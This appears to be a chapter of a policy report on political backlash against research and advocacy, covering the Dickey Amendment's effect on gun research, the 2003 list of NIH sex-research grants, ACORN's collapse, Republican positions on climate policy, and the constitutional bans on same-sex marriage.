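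## Gun and sexual-health research after political attacks

The Dickey Amendment bars the use of certain public money to promote gun control. Congress first passed it in 1996 as part of a one-year spending law and has kept renewing it. The amendment does not prohibit research, yet the CDC largely stopped funding studies of guns for more than twenty years. In 2003, critics in Congress circulated a list of researchers who studied sex and drug use. None of the researchers lost a grant over it, but many changed how they worked.

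### What the Dickey Amendment prohibited

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study, funded through the CDC's injury centre, which found that homicides were more common in homes with guns. The National Rifle Association, the country's main gun-rights lobby, then pressed Congress to abolish the centre. Congress kept it, but Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, added a sentence to the spending bill that barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had spent on gun research the year before, to research on brain injuries.

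Critics of the gun research had some reasonable objections. Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, argued that people who already face danger are more likely to buy a gun, so homes with guns could see more killings even if the guns gave some protection. Congress can also reasonably refuse to pay for advocacy. At the same congressional hearing, Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said that research money had to "make a difference, not just prove a political point" (Mother Jones' *A Year After Parkland*).

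But nobody said where research ended and promotion began. A study finding that licensing gun buyers reduces murders gives people a reason to support licensing, and officials could not be sure that Congress would distinguish such a study from promotion. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, write that the amendment left both CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study. Kellermann later wrote that no federal employee "was willing to risk his or her career" to find out. Managers had little to lose by turning down a good proposal, whereas Congress might have cut the agency's budget again if they approved it.

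Despite this caution, the CDC still funded some work on violence, including several studies that Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, ran after 1996. Webster (2019) told Congress in *The Need for Federal Funding of Public Health Research on Gun Violence* that these studies did not really examine how access to guns contributed to violence or how shooters got their guns. He blamed the CDC's reluctance on the budget cut and on Congress's failure to provide money afterwards.

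Losing money in 1996 probably did more to deter the CDC from gun research than the restriction itself did. Congress extended the same restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from the 2012 budget onwards. NIH kept funding gun research anyway, and in 2013 it used the word "firearm" in a call for proposals for the first time. By Lott's count, it supplied 98.8% of federal money for gun research between 2011 and 2014. Both agencies were under the same wording, but only the CDC had lost money over the subject. NIH is also much larger, so a quarrel over guns threatened less of its work.

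### How much research was missing

David Stark, a physician, heard a radio report about the amendment in December 2015 and decided to measure its effects. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, compared 30 leading causes of death in the United States. For each cause they took the death rate from 2004 to 2014, and the federal research funding and number of publications from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line of this form:

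log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

One fitted line predicts how much funding a cause of death would receive, given its number of deaths, if it followed the general pattern across all 30 causes. A second line does the same for publications. For guns, the lines predicted $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 publications. The actual figures were $22 million (1.6% of the prediction) and 1,738 publications (4.5%). Relative to deaths, guns were the least-researched cause and the second-least funded. Car crashes, which killed only slightly more people, had 44,710 publications, a little more than predicted.

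The gap is enormous, but the study compares funding over a single period, so it can't separate the amendment's effect from older neglect of injury research. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths, though no amendment discouraged it. Stark and Shah also cite a 1986 article, published ten years before the amendment, for the point that injury research in general lacks support.

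They also chose an awkward example when they wrote that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Death certificates recorded about 391,000 sepsis deaths over eleven years, but another CDC estimate was as high as 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace (2017), a news outlet that covers gun violence, that he might emphasise car crashes instead if he rewrote the article.

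Lott objected more broadly that a dollar may not save as many lives in one field as in another. Testing a drug costs more than analysing crime records police have already collected, and a search of medical journals misses work by economists and criminologists. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but perhaps not a more than sixtyfold one.

Comparing the years before and after 1996 is a better test, and here the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they were describing much the same figures. Lott found that medical journals published roughly the same number of gun articles each year from 1996 to 2012, and concluded that the amendment had not reduced research. But the total number of medical articles grew by 133% over that period, so a constant number of gun articles meant a 57% drop in their share of the total. The advocacy group Mayors Against Illegal Guns had claimed a drop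 of 60%.

A steady number of gun studies could still be a loss if the number would have grown without the Dickey Amendment. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured gun research as a share of all publications in the clinical, life and social sciences. The share grew by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996 and then stopped growing. Because a statistical program identified the turning points from the data, the break at 1996 is fairly strong evidence that the amendment, or the fight around it, held the field back.

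The share then fell by about 8% a year from 2002 to 2011, which more than halved it. Some delay makes sense, because researchers publish for years on old grants, and students who chose another subject in 1997 would have published their first papers some years later. But gun murders had also fallen sharply during the 1990s, which made the subject less urgent. The steepest long decline was in the social and behavioural sciences, which probably include many criminologists, whose usual federal funder, the Justice Department, was not subject to the amendment.

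A different restriction may explain part of that decline. In 2003 Congress limited researchers' access to records that trace guns used in crimes back to the shops that sold them. Earlier studies of these records had found that a very small percentage of dealers sold about 60% of those guns. Webster, who had used the records to study whether better supervision of dealers kept guns from criminals, said that researchers could almost never get such detailed data after 2003.

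### Whether the field recovered when the money did

Publications recovered before Congress restored the funding. By Chien and colleagues' measure, the share of gun research grew by about 20% a year from 2011 to 2018, more than tripling. The most likely cause is the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. In January 2013, President Obama told the CDC to resume research. Private donors also raised their spending.

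Obama asked for $10 million for the CDC's gun research in every budget from 2014 to 2017, and Vice reports that Congress refused each time. Dickey, who wrote the restriction on this research, had already changed his mind. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre, wrote that the agency should be able to study gun violence. But *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) reports that in December 2015 Congress rejected language that would have removed the restriction.

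In March 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress said in a report attached to a spending bill that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no money for this research. A year later, Webster told Congress that the CDC had not focused on access to guns for more than two decades. Clearer wording did not seem to be enough, though one year is a short time to judge. The 2020 budget provided $25 million for this research, half for the CDC and half for NIH.

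Counts of federal spending on gun research vary widely, probably because people disagree about how much of a study has to concern guns for it to count. The table converts them into yearly averages. It includes figures from The Trace (2024) and from *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which covers grants from several agencies.

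| Years | Counted by | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2015 | Stark and Shah | $1.8 million |
| 2005–2015 | The Trace | under $0.5 million |
| 2015–2018 | Lott | $10.8 million |
| 2015–2019 | The Trace | $4.9 million |
| 2020–2022 | Lin and colleagues, NIH and CDC only | $49.8 million |
| 2020–2024 | The Trace | about $27 million |

Federal money had started to grow before 2020, mostly through NIH, and it grew much faster afterwards.

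Researchers returned to the field more slowly than funding did. One researcher quoted in The Politic's *The Right to Research* said that when she started in 2010 or 2011, fewer than ten people in public health worked full-time on gun research. "You can't just flip on a light switch," Kelly Drane of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, told The Trace. Drane blamed a shortage of researchers for the uneven distribution of the new grants. The University of Michigan alone received 23% of the money. In a 2023 application, a hospital requested money partly to train a specialist in young people's drug use as a firearm researcher.

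The careers that the attack prevented are harder to count. Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, tried to trace who had trained whom. He defined founders as people who published on guns without a senior co-author who had already led a paper on the subject. He counted 14 founders by 1990, 17 more in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. New founders kept arriving after 1996, but no more came in the 2000s than in the 1990s, even though medical research as a whole was expanding quickly. Only 35% of the founders' trainees went on to train someone else, but Wiebe did not compare this share with any other field's. He also started from prominent researchers he knew by reputation, so he may have missed people who left early.

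By 2024 the field had grown. Cassandra Crifasi, who helps run a gun violence centre at Johns Hopkins, told The Trace that a 2018 conference drew about 60 researchers and one in 2023 drew 700, though the first covered only children and teenagers, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. But research on some subjects had not recovered. Of the 127 projects The Trace found, 57 concerned violence among children and 36 concerned suicide. None examined one of the subjects closest to gun regulation, how guns get from legal shops to the black market, though a panel of experts had asked for such work in 2018. The restrictions on tracing records may be one reason. The count also left out the Justice Department, which is more likely to fund that subject.

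The $25 million has survived repeated attempts to remove it. In November 2023 the House voted, largely along party lines, to restore the freeze. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced a reorganisation that would have eliminated the CDC's injury centre, and the White House budget office held back the centre's money for gun research until August. The House's 2026 spending bill included no money for the research, according to GIFFORDS (2025), a gun-control group. Senators from both parties supported keeping the money, and the final 2026 budget again gave $12.5 million to each agency. The CDC's share is more than twice what it lost in 1996, even after adjusting for inflation.

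However, it is unclear how much of the gun research money appropriated for 2026 has reached researchers. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports experts' view that the agency's steady total budget hides deeper disruption for the scientists it funds. The Dickey Amendment also remained in place, and Crifasi said in 2024 that people were still anxious about gun research because "the winds of politics might change every handful of years". The votes of 2023 and 2025 make that anxiety look more like a reasonable response to current politics than a holdover from 1996.

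### The list of 2003

The gun researchers had lost funding, so the effect of fear is hard to separate from the effect of a smaller budget. It is easier to isolate among the researchers on the 2003 list. In July of that year Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. He said they deserved public money much less than research on "devastating diseases" did. The House rejected his amendment by two votes.

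In October, Republicans in Congress asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify those five grants and five others. The next day a congressional aide sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants funded research on sexual behaviour, drug use or other matters connected with HIV. The Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore the list. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Zerhouni still ordered a review of every grant on it. The reviewers judged all the grants scientifically sound, Zerhouni defended them to Congress, and NIH cancelled none.

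For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Joanna Kempner, a sociologist at Rutgers University, asked the researchers what they did after the attacks. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, for about an hour each, and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162 people whose grants had come under attack, either on the list or in Congress, and 82 (51%) replied.

| What researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
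|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) |
| Felt pride at being on the list | 10% |

Researchers deleted words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Most saw this relabeling as cosmetic. Some gave up more by changing what they studied. One switched from studying single people and sexual minorities to studying married heterosexual couples. Others avoided subjects such as abortion, condom use and teenagers' sexual health.

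NIH staff encouraged some of this caution. Researchers said that project officers, who advise applicants, often recommended removing the words, and one researcher said the advice could amount to "doing a different project". The officers may well have been trying to protect the research, but they were privately helping applicants hide what they studied even though NIH's director had publicly defended every grant.

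This may explain why only 34% of the researchers surveyed thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen, although some 55% thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Many seem to have believed that careful wording would protect them. Nearly all had applied to NIH again because they thought only federal grants could pay for large studies.

The attack strengthened some researchers' commitment. Besides the 10% who felt pride, 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called their place on the list a "badge of honor" or a reason to finish the work. But Kempner found that these researchers often censored themselves too.

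These percentages are limited evidence of the controversy's effect. The researchers were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier, and Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked. Such people might have made the same changes, because the Bush administration was also restricting HIV work in other ways. From 2003, for example, researchers funded by the US foreign aid agency could not work with organisations thought to assist sex workers. Scientists had also removed risky words from applications before the list existed. Kempner accepts that the study cannot prove the controversy caused the self-censorship.

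The people who replied may also have been unusual. Three refused to take part because they feared that somebody might subpoena the answers, while eight were especially keen to help. If none of the 80 people who did not reply had changed anything, the share who dropped studies would be about 9% instead of 17%. That would still be a large effect, given that the list's senders had disowned it and nobody lost a grant because of it. The survey could also have missed the most serious losses, because it covered only people successful enough to lead an NIH grant. It would not have included a graduate student who read about the list and chose another subject.

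Kempner could not easily use grant records to check whether NIH was funding less research on sexuality, because the researchers had deleted the words she would have searched for. Any count of the word "safety" in AI grants would have the same problem.

The survey ended in 2006, so it shows only that caution lasted about three years, and nobody seems to have followed up with the same people since. A new survey could no longer isolate the effect of the list, because in 2025 NIH itself cancelled many grants for research on the health of gay and transgender people. Those cancellations would have made a scientist who left the subject in 2003 and stayed away feel that she had made the right choice.

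## ACORN, climate policy and same-sex marriage after backlash

The researchers on the 2003 list could still apply for grants. The Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN), a national group that campaigned for poor families, lost most of its money within months of an attack in 2009 and closed the next year. The movements for climate policy and same-sex marriage also met fierce opposition in those years, but both survived.

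### How ACORN closed

ACORN began in 1970, and by 2009 it had 500,000 members, according to its general counsel. It worked on affordable housing, helped people facing foreclosure and registered voters. Republicans had attacked its voter registration work for years, and John McCain accused ACORN of massive fraud during his 2008 presidential campaign.

In July and August 2009 two conservative activists, James O'Keefe and Hannah Giles, took hidden cameras into ACORN offices in eight cities. Giles dressed as a prostitute, and the pair asked how to hide the income of a brothel that would use underage girls. Some employees seemed willing to help. The first video appeared on September 10. The Census Bureau ended its partnership with ACORN the next day, the Senate voted to cut off ACORN's federal money on September 14, and the House followed on September 17, 345 to 75. No official inquiry into the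 videos had reported by then.

By April 2010 ACORN's annual budget had fallen from $25 million to $4 million, and its staff from at least 350 people to four. Federal money had made up only about a tenth of the budget, so the votes in Congress can directly explain at most $2.5 million of the $21 million it lost. Most of the rest had come from members' dues and private foundations, and nearly all the foundations had stopped giving. The federal cut-off mattered more to groups related to ACORN. *ACORN* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted about $48 million in federal awards to ACORN and possibly related groups between 2005 and 2009. More than half of that was awarded in a single year to ACORN Housing Corporation, a separate body that counselled homeowners.

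The findings in ACORN's favour came too late or made no difference.

| Date | Who | What they decided or found |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Scott Harshbarger, a lawyer ACORN hired | Some advice was "unprofessional and inappropriate", but employees broke no law |
| December 2009 | Congressional Research Service | No breach of federal funding terms in five years |
| March 1, 2010 | Brooklyn district attorney | No crime by the staff filmed in Brooklyn |
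| March 22, 2010 | ACORN's board | To close the remaining offices by April 1 |
| April 1, 2010 | California attorney general | No prosecutable crime by the staff filmed in California |
| June 2010 | GAO, preliminary report | Most investigations of ACORN had ended without prosecution |

The California investigators obtained the unedited tapes by promising O'Keefe and Giles immunity from prosecution. One ACORN employee in San Diego, who appeared in the video to offer help smuggling girls across the border, had reported the plan to the police. ACORN had already fired him. He sued O'Keefe and Giles, who later paid him a total of $150,000.

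### What ACORN had done wrong

The GAO's preliminary findings did not clear ACORN of misusing public money, although its chief executive, Bertha Lewis, called them a vindication and The Hill's *ACORN gets ‘vindicated’ by GAO, but remains in decline* interpreted them that way. The GAO found that federal agencies had mostly failed to notice problems with their grants, and when inspectors looked more closely they found poor records of how ACORN and related groups had spent the money. One of 22 federal cases and investigations ended with eight people pleading guilty to voter registration fraud.

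Critics distrusted the GAO for the opposite reason. Capital Research Center's *New GAO Report on ACORN is Compromised* (2010) complained that ACORN's lawyer had asked for changes to the preliminary report and got them. But the GAO routinely shows drafts to the people it writes about, and for the final report it invited comments from 45 agencies and organisations.

ACORN's worst failing, which was unrelated to the videos, was an embezzlement that a few senior people concealed. Dale Rathke, the brother of ACORN's founder, Wade Rathke, stole nearly $1 million from the organisation around 1999 and 2000. The senior people who learned of it told neither the police nor most of the board, and recorded the missing money as a loan. The family agreed to repay $30,000 a year, which would have taken about three decades. The theft became public in 2008, and the Catholic Campaign for Human Development,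 a large church funder, stopped its grants that year.

So some donors were leaving before O'Keefe began filming. Still, ACORN had survived the embezzlement scandal for more than a year, and it collapsed within about six months of the videos. Sonja Merchant-Jones, who had helped lead its Maryland chapter, said, "That 20-minute video ruined 40 years of good work." She added that ACORN might not have fallen so easily if it had dealt with its own problems first. She seems right on both points. A foundation that already knew of one cover-up had little reason to wait for an investigation of the videos.

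### The former branches

About half of ACORN's 30 state chapters had disbanded by March 2010. Others, including the two largest, cut ties with the national organisation and took new names. The New York chapter's leaders founded New York Communities for Change, which helped organise the 2012 fast-food strikes that started the national campaign for a $15 minimum wage. The California chapter's leaders founded the Alliance of Californians for Community Empowerment, which still campaigns for tenants.

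ACORN Housing became Affordable Housing Centers of America. The housing department decided in a memo that the renamed body was not an ACORN affiliate, although ACORN's organisers had founded it and the two had shared executives and addresses, according to Fox News' *Federal agencies slow to implement ACORN funding cutoff, report finds*. The GAO reached a similar conclusion. Agencies revoked three awards to other affiliated groups in 2010. The new name, together with a real legal separation, kept some of the work eligible for public money.

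No group replaced ACORN's national organisation. Without a head office, a tenants' group in Oakland can still fight a landlord, but it can't run a voter registration drive in Ohio. Congress kept banning payments to ACORN by name after ACORN had closed.

### The eight Republicans and Bob Inglis

On June 26, 2009, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The government would have set a falling limit on total emissions and issued permits up to that limit, which companies could trade. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. The Senate never voted on the bill, so, as with SB 1047, there was no rule to repeal.

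Opponents put the eight on a mock wanted poster, but Republican voters were kinder to them than the poster suggests.

| Republican who voted yes | What happened in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Mary Bono Mack, California | Won her primary with 71% |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | Won his primary with 75% |
| Christopher Smith, New Jersey | Won his primary by about two to one |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | Won his primary with 56%, against three challengers |
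| Dave Reichert, Washington | Re-elected |
| Mark Kirk, Illinois | Won a Senate seat |
| Mike Castle, Delaware | Lost a Senate primary to Christine O'Donnell |
| John McHugh, New York | Already gone, to become secretary of the army |

Most of the primary figures come from Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP's Turncoat "Cap and Tax 8"*, which appeared that summer and predicted that Castle would also win easily. When Kirk ran statewide in Illinois, he dropped his support for cap and trade and said he would vote against it in the Senate.

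Bob Inglis, the Republican congressman whom people remember as the victim of climate politics, voted against cap and trade, which he thought was a big tax increase. He proposed a tax on carbon dioxide instead, with an equal cut in payroll taxes. He represented a very conservative part of South Carolina, and in June 2010 he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by 71% to 29% (The Christian Science Monitor, *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*).

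Bob Inglis told Breslow (2012) about the moment he thought had hurt him. A Christian radio host asked the candidates, in front of a few hundred Republicans in a tent, whether they believed people were changing the climate. The crowd booed Inglis when he said yes, an answer he called his "most enduring heresy".

Inglis had broken with conservatives in other ways too. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010) also cited his vote against sending more troops to Iraq, and Fox News' *S.C. Congressman Bob Inglis Ousted in GOP Runoff* cited his votes for the bank bailouts and his advice to turn off the commentator Glenn Beck. Inglis himself told the Monitor in 2010 that he lost because he wouldn't repeat conspiracy theories about President Obama. He emphasised climate two years later, when he was starting an organisation to persuade conservatives to support a carbon tax. He had also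 won his 2008 primary comfortably, even though an opponent called him the Al Gore of the Republican Party. His views on climate probably lost him votes in 2010, but they aren't enough to explain a 42-point defeat.

Other Republicans could be deterred without knowing the exact causes. Inglis said in 2012 that many of his former colleagues knew the science and were afraid to say so, because "the first people up out of the foxholes get their heads blown off".

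### Later votes in the House

Since 2009, House Republicans have voted three times on non-binding resolutions condemning a carbon tax. A carbon tax and emissions trading are different policies, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Vote | Result | Republicans on the side of climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading, 2009 | 219–212 for | 8 |
| Against a carbon tax, 2016 | 237–163 for | 0 |
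| Against a carbon tax, 2018 | 229–180 for | 6 |
| Against a carbon tax, 2024 | 222–196 for | 1 |

The totals for 2016 and 2018 are in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes*, whose title now looks optimistic. Support among House Republicans was already below one in twenty in 2009. But four of the eight supporters, Lance, LoBiondo, Reichert and Smith, were still in the House in 2016 and 2018, and none of them broke with their party again by voting against either resolution.

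Joining the House's Climate Solutions Caucus committed Republicans to little. The caucus had 43 Republicans in 2018, and according to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*, only four of them opposed the resolution. By 2024, five of the six Republicans who dissented in 2018 had left Congress. Two of them, Carlos Curbelo and Mia Love, had lost to Democrats, so Republican primary voters did not remove them. Washington Examiner's *All but one House Republican votes to condemn carbon tax* notes that the party also held fewer competitive districts by then. The one dissenter still in Congress, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, had written a carbon tax bill.

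### What Republican voters came to believe

Republican and Democratic voters were once fairly close on climate. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats thought human activity was the main cause of global warming, compared with 28% and 90% in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. The gap grew from 20 points to 62, far wider than in any of the polls on regulating AI. In 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about the climate, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

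Much of the Republican change came too early for the House vote to have caused it. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) reported that the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 62% in 2007 to 49% in April 2008, and then to 35% a few months after the vote. So nearly half of the fall happened before Obama became the Democratic nominee. The partisan divide over the environment had also been growing for longer. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party mattered more and more to how much people cared about the environment. On global warming, people divided by party only as they learned about the subject and about their leaders' positions.

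The recession is the main rival explanation. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, argued that people who feared for their jobs became less willing to believe in a problem that looked expensive to fix. They had good evidence from Europe, where concern fell furthest in the countries where unemployment rose most. They also predicted that opinion would recover with the job market, as quoted in Fox News' *Climate concerns ebb in face of hard times, study says*.

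The share of Americans who told Gallup that humans cause climate change hit its low of 50% in 2010 and has been at 60% or more since 2016. Belief among Republicans didn't recover in the same way, so the recession can't explain why their doubts lasted.

A study that surveyed the same 1,043 people in 2008 and 2011 further weakens the economic explanation. According to NCEL, an association of state legislators interested in the environment, people whose local economy got worse were no more likely to lose their belief in climate change. Their beliefs did move with the environmental voting record of their own member of Congress, though the influence could run either way, because politicians also follow their voters. The Journalist's Resource reports that another study, by Robert Brulle and two colleagues, found a similar pattern: public concern rose with Democratic statements in Congress and fell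 with Republican votes against environmental bills.

On this evidence, the fight of 2009 and 2010 deepened a division that had been growing for years. The best sign that party leaders made a difference is how quickly they changed position. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported emissions trading, and two years later hardly any Republican running for Congress did.

The position has weakened a little among the young. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), about four in ten Republicans under 30 blamed human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or older. Policy questions can also produce much more agreement than questions about causes. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports a 2026 survey of American voters in which 76% of moderate and liberal Republicans, and 45% of conservative ones, supported regulating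 carbon dioxide as a pollutant. But Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that only 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy, compared with 87% of Democrats, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout a decade of polling.

### The scientists' emails

In November 2009, a month after Pew published its survey, somebody posted online more than 1,000 stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics said the emails showed a conspiracy to manipulate data. Several investigations found nothing to support this.

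Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that trust in climate scientists had fallen significantly. The working-paper version attributes part of the fall to the Climategate emails, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans in general still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

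*Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, describes a June 2010 survey in which about a third of Americans remembered hearing something about the emails. Of those, 71% could recall no details, so roughly one American in ten knew anything specific. A similar share, 9%, said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

Two studies together suggest that the public's trust in scientists fell for a while and then recovered. Leiserowitz and colleagues found the drop. The Stanford group concludes that trust never wavered, because 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in environmental scientists in 2006 and 74% did in 2020, but two surveys fourteen years apart can't rule out a dip in between. The Stanford figures also don't separate the parties, so it is unclear whether conservatives, who lost the most trust, regained it. As in the experiments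 on corrected accusations, clearing the scientists may not have restored their reputation with people who already disliked their conclusions.

### The bans on same-sex marriage

Supporters of same-sex marriage won their first important cases in state courts. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state would need a compelling reason to refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which stopped the federal government from recognising same-sex marriages. The highest court in Massachusetts legalised them in November 2003, and the next year voters in 13 states added bans to their constitutions. By 2012 about 30 states had constitutional bans.

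Nearly all of these states already refused to marry same-sex couples, so most of the bans took away nothing that couples had. The main exception was California's Proposition 8, which in November 2008 stopped the same-sex marriages that a court had allowed since June. The bans made same-sex marriage harder to legalise later. A state court can strike down an ordinary law under the state's constitution, as the Massachusetts court did, but it can't use that constitution to strike down a ban written into it. Legislators couldn't legalise same-sex marriage either without first asking voters to remove the ban.

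The court victories probably caused many of the bans, or at least influenced their timing, since opponents said openly that they wanted to stop judges in their own states from copying Massachusetts. Republican strategists may also have liked having the question on the ballot in a presidential year.

Public support for same-sex marriage kept rising despite the backlash. About a quarter of Americans favoured it in 1996, around two in five in 2004, and about 60% by the spring of 2015. Oregon voters banned same-sex marriage in 2004 with 57% of the vote. Ten years later, campaigners were preparing a vote to repeal the ban when a federal judge struck the ban down.

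### The search for an opinion backlash

Some supporters of gay rights feared that winning too quickly would turn the public against them, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg publicly expressed the same worry. Benjamin Bishin and three other political scientists tested this fear. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015) defines opinion backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo. This definition is narrower than Patashnik's, which also covers organised campaigns.

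For the experiment in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly gave each person one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another, the state legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as the comparison. The participants then said how warmly they felt towards gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

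People who read about the court's decision were no colder than people who read about guns, although a backlash should have made them colder. The same was true among evangelical Christians and people who strongly believed in social hierarchy, the groups the researchers had expected to react most.

An invented story about Oregon may be too mild to anger anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. On June 26, 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down a central part of the Defense of Marriage Act and, in a separate case, cleared the way for same-sex marriages to resume in California. In the following days, the researchers gave the gun control story to a new group of people and again found no meaningful difference between their answers and those of people who had read it before the rulings. *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage* (2013) made an earlier comparison using the court's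 hearings that spring, in which the public seemed to have become slightly warmer.

How small a change could the experiment have missed? If the participants were divided evenly, about 600 read each story. Suppose their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 28 points, a rough guess. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of size n is then

1.96 × 28 × √(2/n),

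or about 3 points for groups of 600. For a subgroup with only 120 people reading each story, it would be about 7 points. The experiment was therefore well able to detect a large shift in the public as a whole, but it could have missed a moderate one among evangelicals.

It also couldn't measure how long a reaction lasts, because it questioned people only once, soon after they had read a story. Surveys taken before and after real changes in the law help show this. *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2015) found no large or long-lasting negative reaction among the general public where same-sex couples gained the right to marry, and some sign that the new policy made people more accepting.

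Some contrary evidence comes from the campaigns for the bans. Donovan and Tolbert, in *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, followed the same people over time and found that religious people became colder towards gays and lesbians in states where marriage was on the ballot, whatever the result. Months of advertising against a group may make people colder towards it, even though a court ruling doesn't.

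In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and colleagues argue that the bans on same-sex marriage came about because political and religious leaders organised people who were already hostile to gay rights, not because the public had turned against them. In Iowa, for example, the supreme court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. National conservative groups paid for a campaign against the judges, and in November 2010 voters removed the three who were up for re-election. The judges lost their jobs even though opponents never got the ban they wanted.

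### What lasted, and what ended it

ACORN closed permanently. A federal judge ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally punished the group without a trial, but an appeals court reversed that decision in August 2010, and ACORN filed for bankruptcy in November. Even winning the case would only have let ACORN apply for grants again, with four employees and no foundation support.

Republican opposition to climate policy has lasted more than seventeen years since the House vote, through a full economic recovery, three changes of president and the investigations that cleared the scientists. No court can order a party to change its position, and the young Republicans who disagree with older ones may come to agree with them as they age.

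The marriage bans had the firmest legal basis of the three losses, yet they are the only one that ended. Alaska's lasted almost sixteen years and Missouri's nearly eleven. A wave of federal court rulings against the bans began in December 2013, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court's decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges* made the rest unenforceable. Rising public support for same-sex marriage made that decision easier to accept, but it had not removed the bans by itself. Voters in Nevada repealed theirs in 2020, and voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii did the same in 2024. Most of the other bans are still in state constitutions and could be enforced again if the court overruled *Obergefell*.
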